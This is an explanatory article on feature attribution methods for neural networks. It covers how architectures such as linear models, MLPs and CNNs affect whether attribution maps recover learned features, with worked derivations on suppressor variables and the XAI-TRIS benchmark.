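# How model architecture affects whether feature attribution methods recover learned features

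## What feature attribution is and what it is meant to recover

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and scores every part of that input, such as each pixel of an image, word of a sentence, or letter of a DNA sequence. The scores form an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap for images. Engineers use these maps to check that a model's predictions are based on sensible features, and scientists use them to find out which parts of their data carry a signal.

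How well attribution maps recover learned features depends partly on the network's architecture. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, trained networks on small grey images that each contained one of two block shapes, a T near the top left corner or an L near the bottom right. In one version of the task, the background was a photograph, and the shape rescaled the photograph's pixel values in the area it covered. A multilayer perceptron, in which every first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, classified 91.2% of the test images correctly, and a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, reached 91.3%. Yet with photographs in the background, the perceptron's maps tended to highlight the noise around the shape, while the convolutional network's maps did well at finding the shape. Across all backgrounds, however, the perceptron's maps did relatively better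 on the tasks where the shapes stayed in fixed positions.

Later work on much larger networks suggests the same. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) fitted a small add-on to each of several pretrained image networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. Several networks reached about 80% of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human ratings. Attribution maps from one architecture were typically stable when the add-on was retrained, but maps from different architectures agreed only weakly. Nobody knows the true cues in those pictures, so the disagreement alone cannot show which maps were right.

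### Computing an attribution map

Feature attribution explains a model's output $f(x)$, usually the score of one class, on an input $x$ with $d$ features. An attribution map is a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, each giving one feature's contribution to $f(x)$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are $d$ unknown scores but only one prediction, so infinitely many maps fit. Every method has to add assumptions to pick one.

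The gradient method starts from linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this over to deep networks by treating the network as linear in the close neighbourhood of one image:

$$\phi_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

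A pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would change the output a lot. Input times gradient also takes the pixel's own value into account:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This estimates how much of the output would disappear if the feature were zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box*.

Both formulas break down where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although it is the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input:

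$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Each feature gets a share of the change in output from baseline to input, and the shares add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the example, $x$ now gets the full credit of 1. The shares depend heavily on the baseline, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). The two features get half the credit each with a baseline of (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it with a baseline of (1, 0). Both attributions are correct, because each explains the change from its own baseline.

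Other methods remove features and watch the output. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The score for feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ becomes known, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. Computing it exactly for $d$ features requires $2^d$ values of $v$, so in practice people use approximations such as Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP.

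LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches random groups of features off and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi_x(z) \big( f(x_z) - g(z) \big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The vector $z$ records which parts of the input stay on, $x_z$ is the altered input, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. When $g$ is linear, as it usually is, its coefficients are the map. Occlusion is cruder. It covers one patch $p$ at a time and records the drop:

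$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ replaced})$$

In occlusion, a patch of the input counts as important if covering it with something neutral lowers the model's output. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the technique for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

The remaining two methods reach inside the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back, layer by layer, to the units that produced it:

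$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance backward from the output to the input. A unit with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ receives a share of $j$'s relevance in proportion to $a_i w_{ij}$, its contribution to $j$'s input. The relevance values at the input layer form the attribution map. LRP has several variants of this rule. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic one reduces to input times gradient if all activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

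Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, normally the last one. That layer holds a set of small grids $A^k$, each showing where one filter responded:

$$\phi = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map, a grid of $Z$ cells, by the average effect of its cells on the class score. It then adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero (ReLU). Software enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the image.

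### The architectures

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its operations, as distinct from the weights it learns in training. The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, which gives each feature one fixed weight. It cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature, and it performed no better than chance on the non-linear tasks in *XAI-TRIS*.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) stacks several such weighted sums with a non-linear function, commonly ReLU, between them. Each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The network therefore applies different weights to a shape when it moves, and has to learn from examples to recognize the shape in each position.

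A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the input and uses the same weights everywhere, so a filter that detects an edge can detect it anywhere in the input. Pooling layers then summarise each neighbourhood by its maximum or average, which makes the output less sensitive to exact position.

Recurrent networks process a sequence one element at a time and carry a running summary, the hidden state, from step to step. The common variants, LSTM and GRU, add gates that control how much of the summary to overwrite.

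A transformer processes all elements of a sequence together; for images, the elements are typically square patches. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average over the other positions, and the network computes these "attention" weights from the input. The weights are poor evidence of what drove the output, although they look like an attribution map. Sarpong and Commey review work in which quite different attention weights gave nearly the same predictions.

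### Informative, relied on, highlighted

In discussions of attribution maps, "the important features" can mean three different sets. The first is the features that are informative in the data, meaning that they are statistically related to the label, alone or together with others. The second is the features the model relies on, meaning that changing them, within the kind of data the model is meant for, changes its output. The third is the features the map highlights.

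A small example distinguishes the three. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses two features, $x_1 = y + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where the label $y$ is either $-1$ or $+1$ and $\eta$ is random noise. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ cancels the noise and recovers the label perfectly. We add a third feature, $x_3 = y$, a clean copy of the label that the trained model does not use. The last two columns give the maps for an input with $y = 1$ and $\eta = -1$, that is, $x = (0, -1, 1)$.

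| Feature | Related to the label? | Does the model rely on it? | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = y + \eta$ | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2 = \eta$ | only in combination with $x_1$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3 = y$ | yes | no | 0 | 0 |

Input times gradient assigns all of the attribution to $x_2$, which is pure noise. This correctly describes the output, since all of it comes from the term $-x_2$ at this input, but it doesn't show which features carry information about the label. Both maps miss $x_3$, the most informative feature, because the model doesn't use it. This happens even though the linear model is flawless and the attributions are computed correctly.

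Which of these counts as a mistake depends on what the attribution is for. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, so in their framework any credit for $x_2$ (a suppressor variable) is false. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that either standard can be right. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while another, which accounts for correlations between features, gave it some. A rejected loan applicant needs the first version, which is true to the model, but a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response may prefer the second, which is true to the data.

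Attribution methods can also highlight features that the model never learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the same watermark on half of each, or no watermark. The first group clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC (the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it stopped predicting the class. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Its presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the area received, while its relation to the class during training explained at most 3%. The watermark did disturb the outputs of the networks trained without it, whose performance fell slightly on watermarked images (0.90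 to 0.87), even though they had never learned it. The definition of reliance therefore has to be limited to the data the model is meant for.

### Two ways in which architecture can matter

The gap between informative and highlighted features therefore has two parts, and architecture can affect either. It can change which features a model learns, so two networks with the same accuracy may have learned different ones. It can also change how well a method recovers the learned features, because the scores depend on the operations they pass through. The second effect can occur without the first. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP can give different maps for two networks whose outputs are identical on every possible input.

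A poor score for an attribution map does not show whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that distinguished the two, so they turned to axioms. In ordinary photographs, even the object's outline is not a reliable answer key, because a network may recognise a bird partly by its background, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes. Planting features in the data helps, but *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that an answer key derived from the data need not match what an imperfectly trained model uses. The metric can also be at fault. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) cites Koo and Eddy, who traced poor maps to filter size and pooling, and adds the case where the network and map are both sound but the metric fails to show it.

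In the perceptron example with photographs behind the shapes, the photographs carried no information about the label, so a network that used only the background would be right half the time. The perceptron reached 91.2% accuracy, so it must have used pixels of the shape. It may also have used the background, because the shape only rescales the photograph, and the surrounding pixels help a network estimate the original values. Or it may have relied almost entirely on the shape, in which case the maps are wrong. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to alter the background, leave the shape unchanged and see whether the output changes.

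## Making test data with known informative features

Researchers cannot use natural data to check whether an attribution map is correct, because they don't know which parts of a natural input matter to the model. For example, a map that traces an object's outline may look convincing even if the outline has nothing to do with the prediction (Yang and Kim, 2019, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*). Expert judgement does not solve this problem, because an expert may reject a correct map when the network has found a pattern that people don't know about yet, or accept a wrong map because it looks familiar (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI needs formalization*).

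Another common check is to delete the features an attribution map highlights and see whether accuracy drops. But the edited inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy may drop for that reason alone. Retraining the network on the edited inputs avoids this problem, but as Yang and Kim point out, it produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain.

Experimenters get around this by adding the informative features themselves. They draw the label at random, then combine a pattern that depends on the label with a background that doesn't. The label can then affect the input only through the pattern. Some add patterns to real data, for example by pasting objects into photographs of scenes or adding artificial lesions to brain scans. XAI-TRIS, the benchmark with the T and L shapes, generates its patterns from scratch, which gives full control over their position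 and strength.

### How XAI-TRIS builds an image

Each XAI-TRIS dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 features per image. Each image has a label $y$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label determines a pattern $a$, which is 1 on the pixels of a tetromino (a shape made of four equal squares) and 0 elsewhere. In most of the tasks, each square measures 8 by 8 pixels, so the shape covers 256 pixels, about 6% of the image. The T and L shapes have the same area, so the number of altered pixels does not reveal the class.

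For most tasks, Clark and colleagues add the shape to the background:

$$x = \alpha \, R(H a) + (1 - \alpha) \, G \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the background, and $H$ blurs the edges of the shape slightly so that it blends in. $R$ moves and rotates the shape in one of the tasks and leaves it unchanged in the others. $G$ smooths the background in one of the three background types. Before mixing, the shapes and backgrounds are scaled by their overall magnitude across the dataset. The weight $\alpha$ then sets the signal-to-noise ratio, from pure background at 0 to pure shape at 1.

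One task uses multiplication instead, pixel by pixel:

$$x = \big(1 - \alpha \, R(H a)\big) \cdot G \eta$$

The factor is 1 outside the shape, so the background there doesn't change. Inside the shape, the factor only rescales the background, so the shape has no effect where the background is zero.

The four tasks differ in what a model has to compute:

| Task | How the classes differ | $\alpha$, white noise | $\alpha$, smoothed noise | $\alpha$, photographs |
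|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T near the top left, or L near the bottom right | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Multiplicative | the same, but the shape rescales the background | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Moved and rotated | T or L at a random place, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| XOR | both shapes in every image, with equal or opposite signs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A weighted sum of pixels solves the linear task, since the sign of the bottom-right sum minus the top-left sum gives the class. This fails in the multiplicative task because rescaling white noise changes its spread but leaves its average at zero. In the moved-and-rotated task, which uses thinner shapes to leave more room for movement, no single position indicates the class.

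In the XOR task, the T and the L each either brighten or darken their area. The label is 0 if both shapes have the same effect and 1 if they have opposite effects. All four combinations are equally common, so knowing whether the T is bright or dark doesn't help predict the label unless one also knows whether the L is bright or dark.

Clark and colleagues chose each $\alpha$ so that the networks suited to the task reached at least 80% accuracy on average. For the moved and rotated shapes, this required a very strong signal, so the shapes stand out far more than objects usually do in real images. Good maps on this task are therefore weaker evidence that an attribution method recovered learned features, because the watermark experiment showed that these methods can highlight conspicuous structures whether or not the network has learned to use them.

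The three backgrounds are white noise, in which every pixel is independent; the same noise after heavy smoothing; and photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, converted to greyscale and centred on zero.

### Which pixels count as ground truth

In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the ground truth contains the pixels of both shape positions, even though each image shows only one shape. A network can solve these tasks using only the top left corner, by predicting class 0 if it contains a T and class 1 if it doesn't. When the image shows an L, this network uses the empty top left corner, so a map that highlights that corner is correct. A network that uses only the bottom right corner can solve the tasks equally well. The ground truth is therefore the set of pixels that a map may highlight, and Clark and colleagues accept that a correct map may cover only part of it.

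For the moved and rotated shapes, the ground truth is only the area the shape covers in each image. A single empty patch provides very little information, because the shape could be anywhere.

The XOR task exposes a gap in the definition behind these choices, association with the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, apply it to each feature $X_d$ separately, with $Y$ as the label:

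$$\mathcal{F}^+ = \{\, d \mid X_d \not\perp Y \,\}$$

In XOR, no single pixel meets this condition, so the definition, read literally, would leave the task with no ground truth. A pixel of the T is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half, so on its own it is independent of the label. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses the same XOR structure to prove that a feature can be irrelevant by itself but relevant once another feature is known.

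*XAI-TRIS* describes its XOR ground truth as equivalent to this definition, but the equivalence fails for single pixels. The XOR ground truth is still reasonable because the paper also accepts features that are associated with the label "by construction", as the two shapes clearly are. However, a feature can then count as informative because of what it reveals about the label together with other features. Suppressor variables also reveal something about the label only together with other features, yet *XAI-TRIS* excludes them.

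### Why a good model gives weight to pure noise

Take the two features from the earlier example, $x_1 = y + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. Any linear model of the two gives

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 y + (w_1 + w_2)\,\eta$$

The noise cancels only if $w_2 = -w_1$, and the output equals the label only if $w_1 = 1$. The best weights are therefore $+1$ and $-1$, so $x_2$, which is pure noise, gets as large a weight as $x_1$ in absolute value. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014).

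The suppressor can get the larger weight. Suppose the noise has a different strength in each feature, with $x_1 = y + d_1 \eta$ and $x_2 = d_2 \eta$. Then the best weights are $1$ and $-d_1/d_2$. If the noise is three times as strong in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the model has to triple $x_2$ to cancel it, so the suppressor's weight is three times the informative feature's in absolute value. Keeping only the features with the highest scores therefore doesn't remove suppressors.

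In practice the second feature is rarely a perfect copy of the noise. Wilming and colleagues worked out the case where the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$:

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the two weights are still almost equal in size. Using $x_2$ cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to about 0.29, which raises the best possible accuracy from about 87% to 97%. When $c$ is zero, the suppressor's weight is also zero.

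The same derivations show that Integrated Gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP also give credit to the suppressor. The Pattern method does not. It scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output, which in the simple example is $y$ and has zero covariance with $x_2$. Pattern can avoid crediting the suppressor because it uses the training data as well as the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this approach to non-linear models.

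Wilming and colleagues tested this in 2021 on images of 8 by 8 pixels. They placed the signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor, noise with a fixed spatial pattern, in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner contained no information about the label, but a model could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. Linear classifiers reached nearly perfect accuracy at the strongest signal. The LIME, SHAP and LRP maps for these classifiers all assigned substantial importance to the upper right corner, and LRP assigned it more than the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distractor. The Pattern method recovered both signal corners and left the right half of the image blank.

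### How smoothing turns the background into suppressors

XAI-TRIS has no separate distractor. Its suppressors come from smoothing the background, which replaces each noise value with a weighted average of its surroundings, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 pixels. Neighbouring pixels then average over mostly the same values. Away from the image borders, the correlation between two background pixels at distance $r$ is

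$$c(r) = e^{-r^2 / 4\sigma^2}$$

This comes to 0.94 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.78 at 10. Now compare a pixel just inside the shape with one 5 pixels away, just outside:

$$x_{\text{in}} = \text{shape} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_{\text{out}} = \text{almost the same noise}$$

These are $x_1$ and $x_2$ again. Subtracting a suitable multiple of the outer pixel removes about 88% of the noise variance from the inner one. A good linear model therefore gives positive weight to pixels in one shape and negative weight to the background around them, and does the reverse for the other shape. The surrounding background also helps in the multiplicative task.

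The accuracies in *XAI-TRIS* fit this account. On the linear task with white noise, the linear model classified 89.7% of test images correctly at $\alpha = 0.03$. With smoothed noise it reached 100%, even though the signal was weaker ($\alpha = 0.02$). The background can't help the model when the noise is white, because a background pixel carries no information about the noise in any other pixel. Photographs fall between the two cases, because nearby pixels often share the same lighting or surface, but the correlation breaks off at edges.

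### Should a correct map highlight suppressors?

Haufe, Wilming, Clark and colleagues argue that it should not, because people take highlighted features to be related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease that is equally common in both sexes, and a marker for it whose normal level differs between them. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. A doctor who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease or, knowing that it doesn't, may decide that the model is unreliable and stop using it.

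Their best argument is that the model alone does not show what a weight means. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, weights of $+1$ and $-1$ would mean that each feature contributes its own evidence about the label. With shared noise, the same weights mean that the model uses $x_2$ only to remove noise from $x_1$. This matters when someone has to act on an attribution map. Haufe and colleagues point out that in a hiring model, weight on a protected attribute such as sex may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features. A map that shows only which features the model uses does not distinguish these cases, though the first needs correction and the second may not.

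The opposing view is that an attribution map should describe the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features are related in the outside world. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, raising the input $x_2$ by one lowers the output by one. A map that assigns zero to $x_2$ therefore misdescribes this function, and anyone who removed $x_2$ because of the map would lose accuracy.

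They also show that a method that accounts for correlations between features can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations assigns 0.25 to each feature, although $x_2$ does not appear in the function. The version that breaks the correlations assigns all 0.5 to $x_1$. A ground truth based only on association with the label would not catch this mistake, because $x_2$, as a copy of $x_1$, is also informative.

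The usual objection to the model-based view is that changing one input alone creates combinations that never occur. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who made this case for risk management, where features are often highly correlated. Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that if the source of the noise changes in the real world, $x_1$ and $x_2$ change together and the output of $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same. In that sense, the model does not depend on the noise. Janzing and colleagues are talking about changing a single input, so both claims are true.

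Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between model-based and data-based SHAP depends on the use, and they ran an experiment to support each. In the first, they ranked the features behind each loan applicant's predicted risk of default and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the model-based ranking. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The data-based ranking, which accounts for correlations, found more of the 40. This result only partly supports data-based SHAP, because it also gives credit to suppressors.

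Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know everything the model uses. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods target the same notion of relevance. Most tests of attribution methods do not meet that condition. *XAI-TRIS*, for example, uses a ground truth derived from the data to score methods designed to describe the model.

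The data-based ground truth is practical because it exists before anyone trains a model and is the same for every architecture. A map that highlights the background would mislead someone looking for features related to the label, but it may still describe the network accurately. This is a serious limitation when comparing architectures. If one network cancels noise using the pixels around the shape and another uses the shape alone, accurate maps of the two would get different scores. White noise largely avoids the problem because a network gains nothing from using the background. Importance outside the ground truth is then a mistake whether the map is judged against the data or the network, unless the network has overfitted to noise in its training images.

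A model-based ground truth would show whether a map describes the network, but testers have to work it out separately for every trained network. They can read it off the weights of a linear model, but for a deep network they have to measure reliance by changing inputs. Wilming and colleagues did not attempt a formal definition for deep networks. Even a correct map does not show that the highlighted features are related to the label. Wilming and colleagues therefore suggest keeping only the highlighted features that also pass a statistical test for association with the label. This would remove suppressors from the map, but it would also remove every pixel in the XOR task if the test were applied to one pixel at a time.

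## Choosing models of increasing complexity

Testers usually start with a linear model because its weights show exactly what it relies on and testers can work out in advance what each attribution method will return. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that a method should give the right answer for linear models, the simplest neural networks, before anyone applies it to a network with millions of parameters.

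### What the methods return for a linear model

Take $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Its gradient with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ for every input, so input times gradient gives $w_i x_i$. In Integrated Gradients, the constant gradient comes out of the integral:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 w_i \, d\alpha = w_i (x_i - x'_i)$$

For SHAP, use the version that breaks the correlations between features. When the features in $S$ are known, the expected output is

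$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \, E[X_j]$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $w_i E[X_i]$ with $w_i x_i$ and changes nothing else. The difference is the same for every $S$, so averaging over all orders gives $\phi_i = w_i (x_i - E[X_i])$.

Here are the scores for $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ at the point (3, 4):

| Method | Formula | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
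| Gradient | $w_i$ | 2 | −1 |
| Input times gradient | $w_i x_i$ | 6 | −4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1) | $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$ | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, feature averages (2, 4) | $w_i (x_i - E[X_i])$ | 2 | 0 |

SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of zero because its value is average, even though the model uses it. The methods differ only in the reference value they compare each feature with. Occlusion also fits this pattern, using the replacement value as the reference, and the basic form of LRP gives $w_i x_i$. Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs for Integrated Gradients on a linear model, but their definition of the method gives the expression above. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations is an exception, because knowing $x_1$ also changes the expected value of $x_2$.

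A linear classifier usually turns its score into a probability with a sigmoid or softmax function. The function multiplies the gradients of all features by the same number, so the gradient and Integrated Gradients maps keep their pattern. SHAP values for the probability no longer follow the simple formula, which is a reason to explain the classifier's score instead.

If one of these maps highlights the wrong pixels, the network's complexity can't be the cause. Either suppressors in the data or chance patterns in a small training set led the model to put weight there, or the method's definition of importance differs from the one used for the ground truth.

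White noise makes the linear task a good control. When every pixel has independent noise of equal strength, the best weights are proportional to the difference between the two class averages. They are positive on the L, negative on the T and zero elsewhere, so the gradient map should show both shapes. If it doesn't, the tester should look for a mistake in the training or the code before testing deeper networks.

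Kindermans and colleagues point out that when inputs share noise, the weights depend more on the noise than on the signal. In the earlier suppressor example, the best weights were $(1, -1)$. If the signal also raises $x_2$, by half as much as it raises $x_1$, the best weights become $(2, -2)$. Their ratio stays the same even though $x_2$ now carries information about the label.

An attribution method that works on linear models may not work on deeper ones. Kindermans and colleagues designed PatternNet and PatternAttribution to be correct for linear models. Clark and colleagues found that both did well on the linear task in XAI-TRIS but generalised less well to most of the non-linear tasks.

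### The three XAI-TRIS models

| Model | Structure | Approximate number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | every pixel connects directly to two outputs | 8,000 |
| MLP | four fully connected layers with ReLU between them | 11 million |
| CNN | four blocks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 filters of 4 by 4 pixels, ReLU and max pooling, then two outputs | 200,000 |

The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes. Clark and colleagues give the MLP's layer widths only for a smaller version of the benchmark, with 8 by 8 pixel images, where each hidden layer is half as wide as the one before. The figure of 11 million parameters assumes that the MLP for the larger images follows the same rule.

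Logistic regression can solve only the linear task. The MLP and the CNN passed the study's 80% accuracy requirement on all four.

No linear classifier can get more than 75% on XOR. Fix any background and consider the four images that combine it with a bright or dark T and a bright or dark L. Write $f_{+-}$ for the score when the T is bright and the L is dark, and so on. In the sum $f_{++} + f_{--}$ the shapes cancel, and they also cancel in $f_{+-} + f_{-+}$, so

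$$f_{++} + f_{--} = f_{+-} + f_{-+}$$

A classifier that predicts class 1 for positive scores gets all four images right only if both scores on the left are negative and both on the right are positive. The two sums then can't be equal, so the classifier gets at least one image wrong. Since the four cases are equally common on every background, its accuracy is at most 75%. A classifier can reach that limit if the shapes stand out clearly, for example by predicting class 0 only when both shapes are bright.

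In practice, logistic regression stayed at chance level, about 50%. The two classes have the same average image because the bright and dark versions of each shape cancel out. Since the classes are also equally common, all-zero weights minimise the logistic loss, so training does not lead to the 75% solution.

The multiplicative task causes the same problem. If the noise has an average of zero and $h_i(y)$ is the blurred shape for class $y$, the average value of pixel $i$ is

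$$E[x_i \mid y] = \big(1 - \alpha \, h_i(y)\big) \, E[\eta_i] = 0$$

for both classes. Only the spread differs. A linear classifier could exploit this slightly with a threshold away from zero, but pairing each background with its negative gives the same 75% limit. With photographs, the class averages can differ at pixels inside the shapes, because a pixel's average over all the photographs need not be exactly zero.

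### What each further model adds

An MLP adds interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature can depend on another. If $s$ and $t$ are $+1$ for a bright shape and $-1$ for a dark one, two ReLU units are enough for XOR:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s - t) = |s + t|$$

This is 2 when the shapes match and 0 when they don't. The same trick measures spread, which solves the multiplicative task. The new difficulty for attribution is that a feature no longer has a fixed effect to report.

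Additive models lie between linear models and MLPs in complexity. They apply a curve $g_i$ to each feature and add up the results, so they are non-linear but have no interactions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for these models, the version of SHAP that breaks correlations gives each feature $g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(X_i)]$. An additive model can therefore help show whether curves or interactions cause a method's errors. Additive models can't solve XOR, because the 75% proof applies to all of them.

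A CNN adds local filters and some tolerance to position, though how much tolerance depends on the details. In the small version of XAI-TRIS, the MLP reached 80% accuracy on the moved and rotated shapes at a weaker signal than the CNN did. Clark and colleagues think the CNN may have needed a stronger signal because it lacked batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations. They had to leave it out because some attribution software did not support it.

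The area of the image that affects each unit also matters. The paper describes pooling that moves one pixel at a time, so a unit in the CNN's last block receives input from only 17 by 17 pixels. The output layer then adds up these units' outputs. If no unit received input from both shapes, the network would be additive in the two shapes and could not exceed 75% accuracy on XOR. It reached 100%, so either the shapes are close enough for some units to cover parts of both or the pooling in the actual code takes larger steps. In a similar test, calculating this area first would help avoid wrongly blaming training for low accuracy.

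Recurrent networks add a way to combine distant features step by step through the hidden state, and transformers add a way to combine them directly within one attention layer. These models suit tests in which the informative features are far apart or their order matters. For small images with one compact shape, they would add unnecessary complexity.

### Why theory predicts trouble in richer models

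Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing at some questions about a flexible model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline:

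$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - E[f(X')]$$

It is linear if, for an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own curve.

The theorem is about someone who looks at a feature's score and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in that feature, for instance whether the output rises or falls. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the same for falling models. Then, however the person interprets the score,

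$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

For example, the one-feature functions $|x - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ and $-|x - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ each have the same value at the input $x = 1$ as at the baseline $x = 0$. Every complete method therefore gives $x$ a score of zero for both functions, as it would for a constant function. The gradient at $x = 1$ distinguishes all three. It is 1 for the first function, which is rising, −1 for the second, which is falling, and 0 for the constant.

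The proof requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside the range the question is about, as a black image normally does. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second requirement, and two hidden units are enough for the example above.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

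- Linear models are exempt, because they can't behave differently near the input and far from it.
- The gradient answers the question correctly if the changes are small enough.
- Running the model many times on altered inputs also works. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.
- Networks trained on real data may be better behaved than the worst case in the proof.

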